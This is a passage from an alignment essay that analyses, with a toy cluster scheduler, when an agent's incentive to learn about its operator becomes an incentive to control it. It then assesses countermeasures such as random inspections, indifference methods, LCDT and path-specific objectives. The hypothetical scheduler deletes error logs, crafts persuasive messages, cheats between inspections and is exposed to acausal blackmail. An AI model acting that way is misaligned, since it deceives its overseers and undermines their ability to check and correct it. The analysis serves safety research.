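On the other hand, as explained earlier, an agent that gains from knowing an outside variable would gain at least as much from controlling it, as long as the variable is a cause of its utility and not just a symptom of something else. This gives the agent a motive to seek control, but doesn't make it able to get it. For example, farmers would gain more from controlling the rain than from predicting it, but they use barometers because they can't control the rain.

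The inequality becomes worrying when the knowledge that lets an agent predict something also lets the agent control it. Suppose the disk log shows errors on half of all evenings, and the operator plans maintenance on exactly those evenings. A scheduler that discovers this can read the log and predict the plan perfectly, which raises its expected score from 6 to 8. If it also has permission to edit the log, it can, without learning anything more, delete the errors before the operator sees them and run the long job every night, for a score of 10.

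Some knowledge is useful for prediction but not for control. The calendar, for example, reflects the plan but doesn't determine it. An agent that knows only correlations may be able to predict its overseers without knowing how to influence them. The theorems about world-models suggest that this protection weakens as agents learn to cope with more changes in their environment.

A model of a person can also make that person easier to influence. Suppose the scheduler knows the operator's plan and can send the operator a message, which takes 1 point off its score. On a night when the operator plans to interrupt, the short jobs earn 6. If the scheduler sends a message and runs the long job, its expected score is 10p − 1, where p is the chance that the message persuades the operator. The message is therefore worth sending only if p is above 70%. A standard request that works half the time would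 give an expected score of 4, so the scheduler doesn't send it. If it studies the operator's past replies and learns to write messages that work 90% of the time, the expected score rises to 8. Persuasion then adds 2 points on the half of nights when the operator plans to interrupt, or an average of 1 point a night.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, more broadly links the risk that an AI will deceive or manipulate its programmers to how advanced its model of human minds is. The claim is plausible, but the entry supports it with argument, not measurements. Everitt and colleagues connect the risk of manipulation to their framework through Stuart Russell's suggestion that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. In their terms, the AI would have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

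### A route that the diagram leaves out

Designers may wrongly believe that no route exists. The scheduler's designers drew no arrow from its decision to the operator's plan, but suppose the scheduler can send a message, and loses 1 point if it does. Suppose it also thinks there is a 10% chance that the message reliably prevents interruptions, perhaps by triggering a forgotten rule in the operator's software, and a 90% chance that it does nothing.

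If the scheduler sends the message without knowing whether it works, and then runs the long job, its expected score is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 4.5

The short jobs are worth 6, so it leaves the operator alone. Now suppose it can first find out whether the message works. If it does, the scheduler sends it, runs the long job and scores 9. If not, the scheduler runs the short jobs and scores 6. Its expected score is

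0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3

The knowledge is worth 0.3 points, all from cases where the scheduler then controls the plan. Here the incentive to know is a first step toward control, because the scheduler lacked only the knowledge it needed to send the message.

The value of this knowledge depends on how likely the scheduler thinks the route is.

| Chance that the message works | Best expected score without knowing | Expected score if it finds out first | Value of finding out |
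|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Above 40%, the scheduler does best to send the message even if it can't find out whether it works, so finding out makes it send the message less often. At 70%, for example, an uninformed scheduler tries to influence the operator every night, while an informed one does so only if it learns that the message works. Finding out doesn't always lead to more attempts at control, but it makes those attempts more likely to succeed.

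The designers' diagram corresponds to the first row, where the scheduler has no reason to find out whether the operator's software reacts to messages. If the scheduler gives up computing time to investigate this anyway, that suggests it believes there is a route the designers left out, although curiosity or habit could lead to the same behaviour. The scheduler's own estimate is what matters, but an ordinary influence diagram doesn't represent it. Everitt and colleagues point to an extension called networks of influence diagrams, which adds nodes for what an agent believes.

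Designers can't remove every route and still have a useful agent. According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, the central difficulty in confining an AI is finding an output channel that can't be used to manipulate its readers but still carries information important enough to matter. The entry's example of a channel that might be safe would report only whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs in standard set theory, and according to the entry, nobody knows how to get a decisive benefit from that. A scheduler that can send the operator a nightly report already has a much wider channel.

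### Cutting the route

The hidden-route example suggests a way to separate two uses of information: adapting to the outside variable and steering it. We can calculate what a piece of information is worth to the agent, then delete the route by which the agent's decision could affect the variable, let the agent choose new policies, and calculate again. The second result is the value of adapting, and the drop from the first is the value of steering.

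Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a similar hypothetical, which Everitt and colleagues mention in their essay: would the agent act differently if its decision did not influence the variable? The test here concerns the value of the agent's information rather than what the agent does.

For the scheduler with a 10% chance of a working message, the test gives these values in points:

| What the scheduler learns before acting | Value with the possible route | Value after cutting it | Lost in the cut |
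|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the message works | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The operator's plan | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2.15 | 2 | 0.15 |

The scheduler uses the operator's plan only to adapt, since a message with a 10% chance of success isn't worth sending even on a night when the operator will interrupt. It uses what it knows about the message only to steer the operator. Once the scheduler knows the plan, knowing about the message is worth half as much, because the scheduler needs to prevent an interruption on only half of all nights.

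The subtraction can mislead when steering is already easy. In an earlier version of the example, the scheduler could send a message that persuaded the operator 80% of the time, and knowing the operator's original plan was worth 0.5 points. Without the message, the same knowledge is worth 2 points, because a scheduler that can't persuade the operator has more need to adapt. Yet the original 0.5 points came entirely from steering more efficiently, because the knowledge changed only the scheduler's decision about when to send the message. So it is also necessary to check which of the agent's choices the information changes.

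The test needs a causal model. Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without one, so records of what an agent looked up and did next will not be enough. Designers could try the test on a real agent by blocking its messages and watching whether it keeps studying the operator, but the agent would have to believe its messages were blocked. A scheduler that thinks there is still a 10% chance of getting a message through expects the same 0.3-point gain from investigating as before.

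### Harm that needs no control

An agent that passes this test can still do harm. When the scheduler cheated between inspections, all the value of its information and all the damage came from adapting.

Unfair treatment can arise in the same way. In an example where a university predicts students' grades, Everitt and colleagues consider removing the predictor's access to each student's high school. Its predictions then no longer respond to race, but race now has a positive value of information because it is a clue to the quality of the school. If the predictor later gains access to race through an unexpected correlation, it will use race in its predictions. It can therefore treat applicants unfairly without any control over their race or schooling.

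Information can also expose an agent to other people's control. Suppose a rival user can cut the cluster's power and threatens to do so unless the scheduler gives up 2 points' worth of computing time. A scheduler that reads and believes the threat will give up the time and score 4 points instead of 6. If the rival knew that the scheduler could not read messages, they would have no reason to make the threat, and the scheduler would keep its 6 points.

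Blackmail is a standard case in decision theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the usual view, which is that it would be better to be irrational in such a case. A victim who would refuse to pay whatever the consequences is a poor target. Ignorance can protect an agent for a similar reason, but only if the blackmailer knows about it. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, Taneva and Wiseman study situations of this general type, in which agents can publicly refuse to look at information meant for them.

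### Modelling distant superintelligences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that an agent could expose itself to blackmail just by thinking about other minds. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* warns against letting an AI model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences, unless its designers are extremely confident in its robustness and its values. In the entry's example, the AI works out what a distant superintelligence devoted to making paperclips would do. Without ever communicating with it, the AI concludes that this superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. The entry also warns that a hostile mind simulated in enough detail might take over the AI from within, that the AI might come to believe it is in someone else's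 simulation, and that it might wrong conscious beings by creating them inside its model.

A threat that nobody sends can matter only to an agent that considers more than what its choice will cause. Everitt and colleagues note that causal influence diagrams in effect assume causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only those effects. Under a logical decision theory, an agent also considers every case where someone else has run or predicted the same reasoning. Suppose the operator runs an exact copy of the scheduler before making the night's plan, and leaves the cluster on only if the copy picks the long job. No arrow leads from the scheduler's choice to the plan, so a causal reasoner treats the plan as settled. A logical reasoner sees that the copy must have made the same choice it makes, so it picks the long job and scores 10. It acts as if it controlled the plan, and a test that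 cuts causal routes would not detect this.

The blackmail argument therefore assumes that the AI can model a dangerous mind in some detail and expects that mind to have made its threat depend on the AI's choice. Arbital accepts that an agent is safe from this danger if it can't model such minds or consider logical decision theories. For the blackmail to work, the AI must also care about what the other mind threatens. A local goal helps because nothing in another galaxy can interrupt tonight's work, and the scheduler would lose nothing by ignoring threats to anything other than that work.

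A related argument removes that protection. According to Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), a distant superintelligence could run so many copies of an AI that the AI couldn't tell whether it was one of them. If there were a million copies and the AI gave each the same weight as the original, it would put the chance of being the original at about one in a million. The entry expects the attack to work if three conditions hold:

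- The AI reasons about what causes its observations.
- It thinks distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- Its goals refer to its environment in such a way that a change in its beliefs about that environment can redirect them.

Many local goals meet the last condition. An agent in a sealed room that wants whatever reward its operator enters would want whatever reward the simulator enters if it thought it was in a simulation. Suppose the scheduler believes that a simulator would give it 10 points for handing over the cluster and nothing for any other choice, while in reality handing over the cluster earns 0 and the short jobs earn 6. If it thinks the chance of being in the simulation is s, it hands over the cluster when 10s exceeds 6(1 − s), or when s is above 37.5%. According to the entry, the immediate cause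 of the harm is the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so the harm could occur even if the superintelligence never ran a single copy.

Critics doubt nearly every step of this argument. One commenter on that entry argued that an AI that became almost certain it was in a simulation would have failed to learn, because a hundred wrong predictions based on that belief should have led it to drop the belief. The reply was that the belief might be true. Simulating an early AI would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so it might actually run the million copies, and a safeguard that corrects only false beliefs would then do nothing.

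Another objection is that carrying out a threat uses resources. A blackmailer would rather have its victim believe the threat without carrying it out, which gives the victim a reason to doubt it. One reader replied, in the comments on Raemon (2023), *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, that carrying out threats might still be worthwhile if it made victims even slightly more likely to comply. Raemon argues that people need not worry, because making a specific deal with an imagined superintelligence would take a mind with vastly more computing power than a human brain. A commenter agreed about humans but warned that this reassurance would no longer apply once advanced AI exists, which is the case that matters for Yudkowsky's argument.

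An AI willing to obey a distant blackmailer would also have to choose which one, since it can imagine countless distant minds with incompatible demands. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that dealings between civilisations that can't communicate would depend much less on threats between pairs than on norms that many of them could work out independently, such as not entering another's territory without consent. Critch believes that no powerful dangers of this kind remain after careful reasoning about the subject, but does not expect AI systems to discover and follow the norms automatically. A reviewer agreed that one should consider all such civilisations together, but found the mathematical case for these particular norms unconvincing.

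Yudkowsky proposes building the first advanced AI so that it does not think about distant superintelligences at all, since no known task for a limited AI requires such thinking. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* objects that the AI might notice the block on its thinking. It couldn't be sure that its designers, rather than an alien mind, had put the block there, and it might remove it to find out. This scenario is as speculative as the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. An AI could instead commit itself to ignoring all threats, but *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that agents who expect others to be learning about them have a motive to make commitments before they know enough to choose them well.

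The same reasoning might even protect people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that an AI that had seized control of the world might treat humans well if it suspected it was in a simulation run by a civilisation that rewarded this.

None of these works reports an AI that behaved in any of these ways. The argument does show that it is not always enough for an agent to have no causal route out of its domain, because its beliefs about the outside can change its choices even when nothing outside has acted on it. For an agent with a narrow goal and a modest ability to model other minds, a predictable inspection is a much more ordinary danger.

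### When the incentive is dangerous

Whether an information incentive is harmless depends mainly on how the agent gets the information, whether it has a route for influencing the variable it wants to know about, and whether that variable concerns an overseer or a natural process. Any route the agent believes in counts, even if its designers left it out of their causal diagram. The conclusions below assume that the agent reasons causally.

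| How the agent learns | Route to the variable? | What the variable concerns | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passively | No | Natural process | A storm forecast arrives | Harmless, apart from side effects of adapting |
| Passively | No | Overseer | Someone posts the inspection dates | No control, but the agent can cheat between inspections |
| Passively | Yes | Natural process | A manual explains what makes the cluster overheat | Usually useful control, risky if other people depend on the same process |
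| Passively | Yes | Overseer | A note says the operator grants every request for more time | A first step toward control if requests raise the score |
| Actively | No | Natural process | The agent buys a better forecast | Harmless if the purchase is, since the agent can still only adapt |
| Actively | No | Overseer | The agent searches the operator's files | Harm from the search itself, as at Hugging Face, and from any cheating that follows |
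| Actively | Yes | Natural process | The agent raises the load to see what trips the power supply | The experiment already affects the process, so its risks come before its benefits |
| Actively | Yes | Overseer | The agent tries out messages to see which ones delay an interruption | The most dangerous case, because the agent is influencing the overseer while it learns how |

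## Can the incentive to know be reduced without making the agent useless?

Designers can keep information about overseers away from an agent, but the agent still has an incentive to get it. They can instead change how the agent is scored so that the information no longer helps it score higher. Other proposals let the agent have the information but try to stop it from planning to influence people.

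### Hiding the calendar

If the operator hides the calendar, which removes the link C → D, the scheduler's expected score falls from 7 to 6, and its incentive to learn the plan grows from 1 point to 2.

The scheduler may then find a proxy for the calendar. In an earlier example, the operator turned down the cooling before every interruption. A scheduler that could read the room temperature in time would predict the plan perfectly and score 8, so hiding the calendar would achieve nothing. The operator could remove the thermometer too, but the scheduler may need it to keep the cluster from overheating.

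Developers who test AI models face the same difficulty. They can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a multiple-choice format, but other clues remain. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) measures how strongly a model's internal activity points in a direction associated with evaluations. It reports that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Context is harder to disguise because a test of whether a model will cheat has to include an opportunity to cheat.

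Another approach is to alter the model's internal activity while it runs, a technique called steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering four models towards the evaluation direction made them talk more about being tested. Steering them the other way did not consistently reduce such talk, but most of the models hardly ever mentioned tests to begin with. Strong steering could also make the models perform worse overall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on whether developers can prevent situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell testing from real use, is still at an early stage.

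### Random inspections

Withholding information works better for inspections. In the inspection example, the scheduler used the dates only to cheat, so the operator loses nothing by keeping them secret. The operator can also wait until the job is finished and then use a random draw to decide whether to check it. The scheduler then has no proxy to find, because nothing that exists before the draw is evidence of its result.

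Random inspections also save the operator work, because predictable ones deter the shortcut only if they happen every night. If the operator instead checks each night at random with probability c, the shortcut has an expected score of 9(1 − c), which is lower than the score for honest work whenever c is above one third.

The scheduler now has a stronger incentive to know about inspections than before. Knowing which nights are unchecked would gain it 3 points on each of them, so a leak of the inspection schedule would be worth more if the operator checked less often. The gain would be an average of 1.5 points a night if the operator checks half the time, and 1.98 if the operator checks 34% of the time.

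This remedy suits checks on ordinary work, because a model gets no warning when developers choose which of its real tasks to check at random. The model may still recognise a test that developers construct, however randomly they schedule it.

### Announcing interruptions

The operator can instead tell the scheduler exactly what will affect its work. Announcing interruptions exactly adds the link X → D, which lets the scheduler score 8. As shown earlier, it also removes the scheduler's reason to investigate the operator, but not its reason to prevent interruptions.

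The drawback is that the operator has to decide early and stick to the decision. If an emergency forces the operator to interrupt on 5% of the nights announced as quiet, the scheduler's expected score falls to 7.75, and knowing about emergencies in advance would raise it by 0.15 points. To keep the announcement exact, the operator must let the long job run even during an emergency.

Announcing inspections would backfire, because it would tell the scheduler when to cheat.

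### Paying for interrupted jobs

The operator can change how the scheduler's work is scored instead of what the scheduler sees. Suppose the scheduler gets 10 points for a long job even if the operator interrupts it. The score no longer depends on the interruption, so the arrow X → U disappears, and the scheduler gains nothing from knowing the plan or controlling it. It runs the long job every night and scores 10, but the work it finishes is worth 5 on average, compared with 6 for an uninformed scheduler under the original scoring and 8 for an informed one.

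A better-chosen reward avoids part of this loss. If every long job earns a fixed 5 points, its true average, the scheduler runs short jobs and finishes 6 points' worth of work. No reward that makes the scheduler ignore the plan can do better, because making the same choice under every plan yields 5 points with long jobs or 6 with short ones. The 2 points still lost are the value of the information. The announcement avoids this loss by giving the scheduler that information.

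Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe several ways to make an agent indifferent to an event. One gives it a fixed reward c whenever the event Z happens, and its ordinary reward R otherwise. If the agent cannot influence Z, its expected reward under a policy π is

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z, π]

The policy affects only the last factor, so the agent acts as if Z were impossible. If the scheduler received a fixed reward on every interrupted night, it would run the long job every night, as if nobody ever interrupted.

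If the agent can influence Z, the size of the payment matters too. With a payment of 6, the scheduler would earn 4 points more on a quiet night, so it would have a reason to prevent interruptions. With a payment of 12, it would have a reason to cause them. Only a payment of 10, which matches what the long job earns on a quiet night, leaves it indifferent to interruptions.

The method can also keep an agent honest. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A human checks 1% of people's IDs, and the robot loses a point for each wrong decision this reveals. The robot earns the most by giving everyone a wristband, which yields 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.5 if it gives them only to people who look old enough. If its reward counts only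 when a human checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The counterfactual oracle described earlier works similarly, earning reward only when nobody reads its answer.

The scheduler's operator could do the same by giving a flat 6 points on unchecked nights. Honest work would still have an expected score of 6, the shortcut would have an expected score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, and knowing the inspection dates would not raise the scheduler's score. As long as the scheduler doesn't know the dates, it still has reason to do the work honestly, so the operator loses no finished work. But if it happens to learn that nobody will check tonight, it has no reason either to cheat or to do the job properly, because it gets 6 whatever it does.

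### Known faults of indifference

An agent that gets full credit for an interrupted job has no reason to prepare for the interruption. Suppose the scheduler can save its progress during a long job. Saving uses 1 point's worth of computing time and preserves 7 points' worth of work if the operator interrupts. Saving every night would raise the average work finished to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8. But a scheduler credited as if no interruption had happened scores 9 if it saves and 10 if it doesn't, so it never saves.

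Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more serious version of this fault in Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for a shutdown button. The proposal adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein pointed out that the adjustment would also make up for any utility the agent lost by making a shutdown go badly. The agent would therefore act as if only its normal goal mattered, and would not keep its shutdown function if it could rewrite its own code.

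Another design has the agent treat the probability of a button press as fixed, for example at 25%. The agent then has no reason to protect or press the button for its own sake, but it can use the button to distort its estimates of other events. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Because it treats a press as only 25% likely, it acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

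*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines an agent that cares only about rare cases in which a hidden mechanism decides whether the button goes down, regardless of who pushes it. This agent also has no reason to push or guard the button. However, it ignores the connection between the button and what people intend, so it would accept bad bets about them. It also plans for cases where people push the button, nothing happens, and they resort to bombs, so it might manipulate them beforehand to prevent this.

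Making an agent indifferent to a button does not always remove its incentive to know about the button. The agent just described would delay important decisions until it saw whether the button had been pressed, because that determines which of its two goals it should pursue. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes another indifferent agent that would accept a small penalty to find out whether someone had pressed its button. This incentive is useful for a shutdown button, since an agent can't obey a command it doesn't know about.

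Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a further weakness in a related method, which compensates an agent for a change of goal. The agent would lose nothing by deleting the compensation from its own reward, so it has no reason to keep the safeguard. They suggest making the compensation slightly unequal so that the safeguard is more stable.

### An AI that cannot model people

Yudkowsky's proposal for a "behaviorist genie" restricts the agent's thinking instead of its score. A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as a genie that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided discussing what went on in people's heads.

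A behaviourist scheduler could still record that blank evenings are usually quiet, and use the calendar to score 7. It could not work out why the operator schedules maintenance, or which message would persuade the operator to postpone it. The scheduler would still gain from being told the plan, so the restriction does not lower the value of information, but it does leave the scheduler fewer ways to infer the plan for itself.

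The proposal would require a class of human models that are detailed enough to be useful but certainly not conscious, and a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person. The detector would also have to catch attempts to model anything that people partly affect, which for the scheduler includes the calendar, the cooling and the power supply. If human monitors had to approve each new subject, an AI that proposed one every second would overwhelm them. Arbital adds that designers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI accept correction.

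The entry calls the loss of ability very severe, because an AI that barely understands people will struggle to learn what they want. But it argues that such an AI could still do important things with its understanding of material objects and technology.

Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that he would be shocked if people gave up so much ability for safety. He thought that would require both unusually good coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way.

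The inspection example supports Christiano's second point. The scheduler is honest only because it doesn't know the inspection dates, so its goal already conflicts with the operator's. But local goals often conflict with what overseers want, and keeping an agent ignorant may still prevent harm while designers look for a better solution.

### Leaving topics out of the training data

For language models, the nearest practical equivalent is to remove a topic from their training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used rules and machine-learning classifiers to filter out documents about biological threats, and found that this need not harm unrelated abilities. Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out, because almost everything people write contains some.

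A narrower approach is to limit what the agent knows about AI oversight. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), with and without discussion of AI. Removing this discussion lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 40% to 22% on questions drawn from textbooks. Adding examples of AI systems behaving well worked much better, cutting the rate from 45% to 9% on another set of questions. Adding documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, raised the rate from 45% to 51%.

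These experiments removed discussion of AI in general, so they do not isolate the effect of knowing about overseers or tests. Their most effective treatment gave the model more text about AI. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* outlines a more direct test: find discussions of AI control and evaluation methods in popular training datasets, then train models without them. O'Brien describes this work as in its early stages.

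Filtering also limits only what a model learns in training. A scheduler that had never read about inspections in training could still learn their dates from a note in its folder.

### Treating people as beyond influence

In 2021, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposed an agent that can model people in detail but plans as if it could not influence them. The agent uses LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") and starts with a causal diagram that marks which variables are decisions by people or other agents. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow in every path from its current decision to any of those decisions or to its own later ones. It then predicts what the others will do from a fixed assumption about its own behaviour, so the prediction is the same for every action it considers.

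Suppose the scheduler can give up 1 point to send a message that has an 80% chance of dissuading an operator who had planned to interrupt. LCDT removes the arrow D → P_after, so the scheduler expects to gain nothing from the message and never sends it. But the plan still affects the score, so knowing it can still improve the choice of job. The scheduler expects 6 points without knowing the plan and 8 if it knows, so its value of information stays at 2, as in the original example.

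These figures assume the scheduler expects not to send the message. If it instead assumed it would send the message half the time, it would estimate a 70% chance of a quiet night and run the long job. But it would never actually send the message, so the true chance would be 50% and the scheduler would average only 5.

LCDT does nothing about the inspection example, where the scheduler can cheat without influencing the operator.

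An LCDT agent loses a lot of ability. The post acknowledges that such an agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", and one commenter noted that if a person decides the agent's reward, every action looks equally good to the agent. The post therefore suggests using LCDT agents mainly to predict what a person, or an idealised group of people consulting one another, would do. An ordinary agent might try to make those people more predictable, but an LCDT agent would see no way to do so.

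Its defenders also hope that an LCDT agent would reveal its faults in training, because it sees no point in behaving well to impress its overseers. In the post's model, an agent that doesn't know whether an overseer will see its action always misbehaves, because it expects to gain if nobody is watching and expects its choice to make no difference if somebody is. This argument is weaker if the agent can recognise training, because it would then be indifferent to how it behaved there and might behave well by chance.

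The discussion under the post raised several other objections:

- **Planning.** If the agent assumes it will do nothing after the current step, it can't carry out plans with several steps. If it assumes it will keep reasoning as it does now, it may start a long-term plan and expect its later self to finish it.
- **Deception without persuasion.** The agent believes it can't change which of two buttons a person will press, but it can predict the choice and rewire the buttons. It would have no reason to hide this, but training might remove only the tricks that people notice.
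- **Inconsistent predictions.** An agent that burns someone's kite may be almost certain that the kite is gone and still expect its owner to keep flying it.
- **Side effects.** The agent might accept great harm to people for a tiny gain, if the harm came about through their decisions. Defenders replied that developers would see this in training and correct it.

The method also fails if the diagram doesn't mark the relevant agents. In an earlier example, a message might prevent interruptions by triggering a forgotten rule in the operator's software. No person's decision lies on that path, so LCDT would not cut it, and finding out whether the message works would still be worth 0.3 points.

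### Ignoring effects through protected variables

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that lets designers choose which variables the agent should not use as a means to its goal. The paper calls a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent earns reward only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. To calculate this reward, designers estimate how the variable would have developed if the agent had taken some default action, then score the agent as if the variable had developed that way.

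For the scheduler, this means scoring it on the work it would have finished if it had sent no message. The table compares four schedulers that can each send the message. LCDT and the path-specific objective give the same results here, although LCDT changes how the scheduler reasons and the path-specific objective changes its score.

| Scheduler | Value of knowing the earlier plan | Average work finished without knowing it | Average work finished if it knows | Messages sent |
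|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | Every night, or half of nights if it knows the plan |
| Paid 10 for every long job | 0 | 5 | 5 | None |
| LCDT | 2 | 6 | 8 | None |
| Path-specific objective | 2 | 6 | 8 | None |

If the scheduler knows the plan, removing its reason to influence the operator lowers the average from 8.5 to 8. Removing its reason to know the plan as well lowers it to 5. By this measure, stopping an agent from steering its overseers reduces performance much less than stopping it from wanting information about them.

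Farquhar and colleagues show how such an agent adapts in a small simulation, where the agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score assumes that the person stays where they are. If it sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, so it still responds to where the person is even though it has no reason to move them.

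They also tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, treating users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. Interests shifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still shifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

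The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage it without trying to. Farquhar and colleagues consider stability hard to prove. Designers also need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult if it is a person's beliefs. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone can't determine what would have happened without the agent's influence, so designers need simulations or further assumptions. They must also make an ethical choice about which variables to protect. For example, if the scheduler's designers protect the operator's plan but not the operator's workload, the scheduler may still have a reason to keep the operator too busy to check its work.
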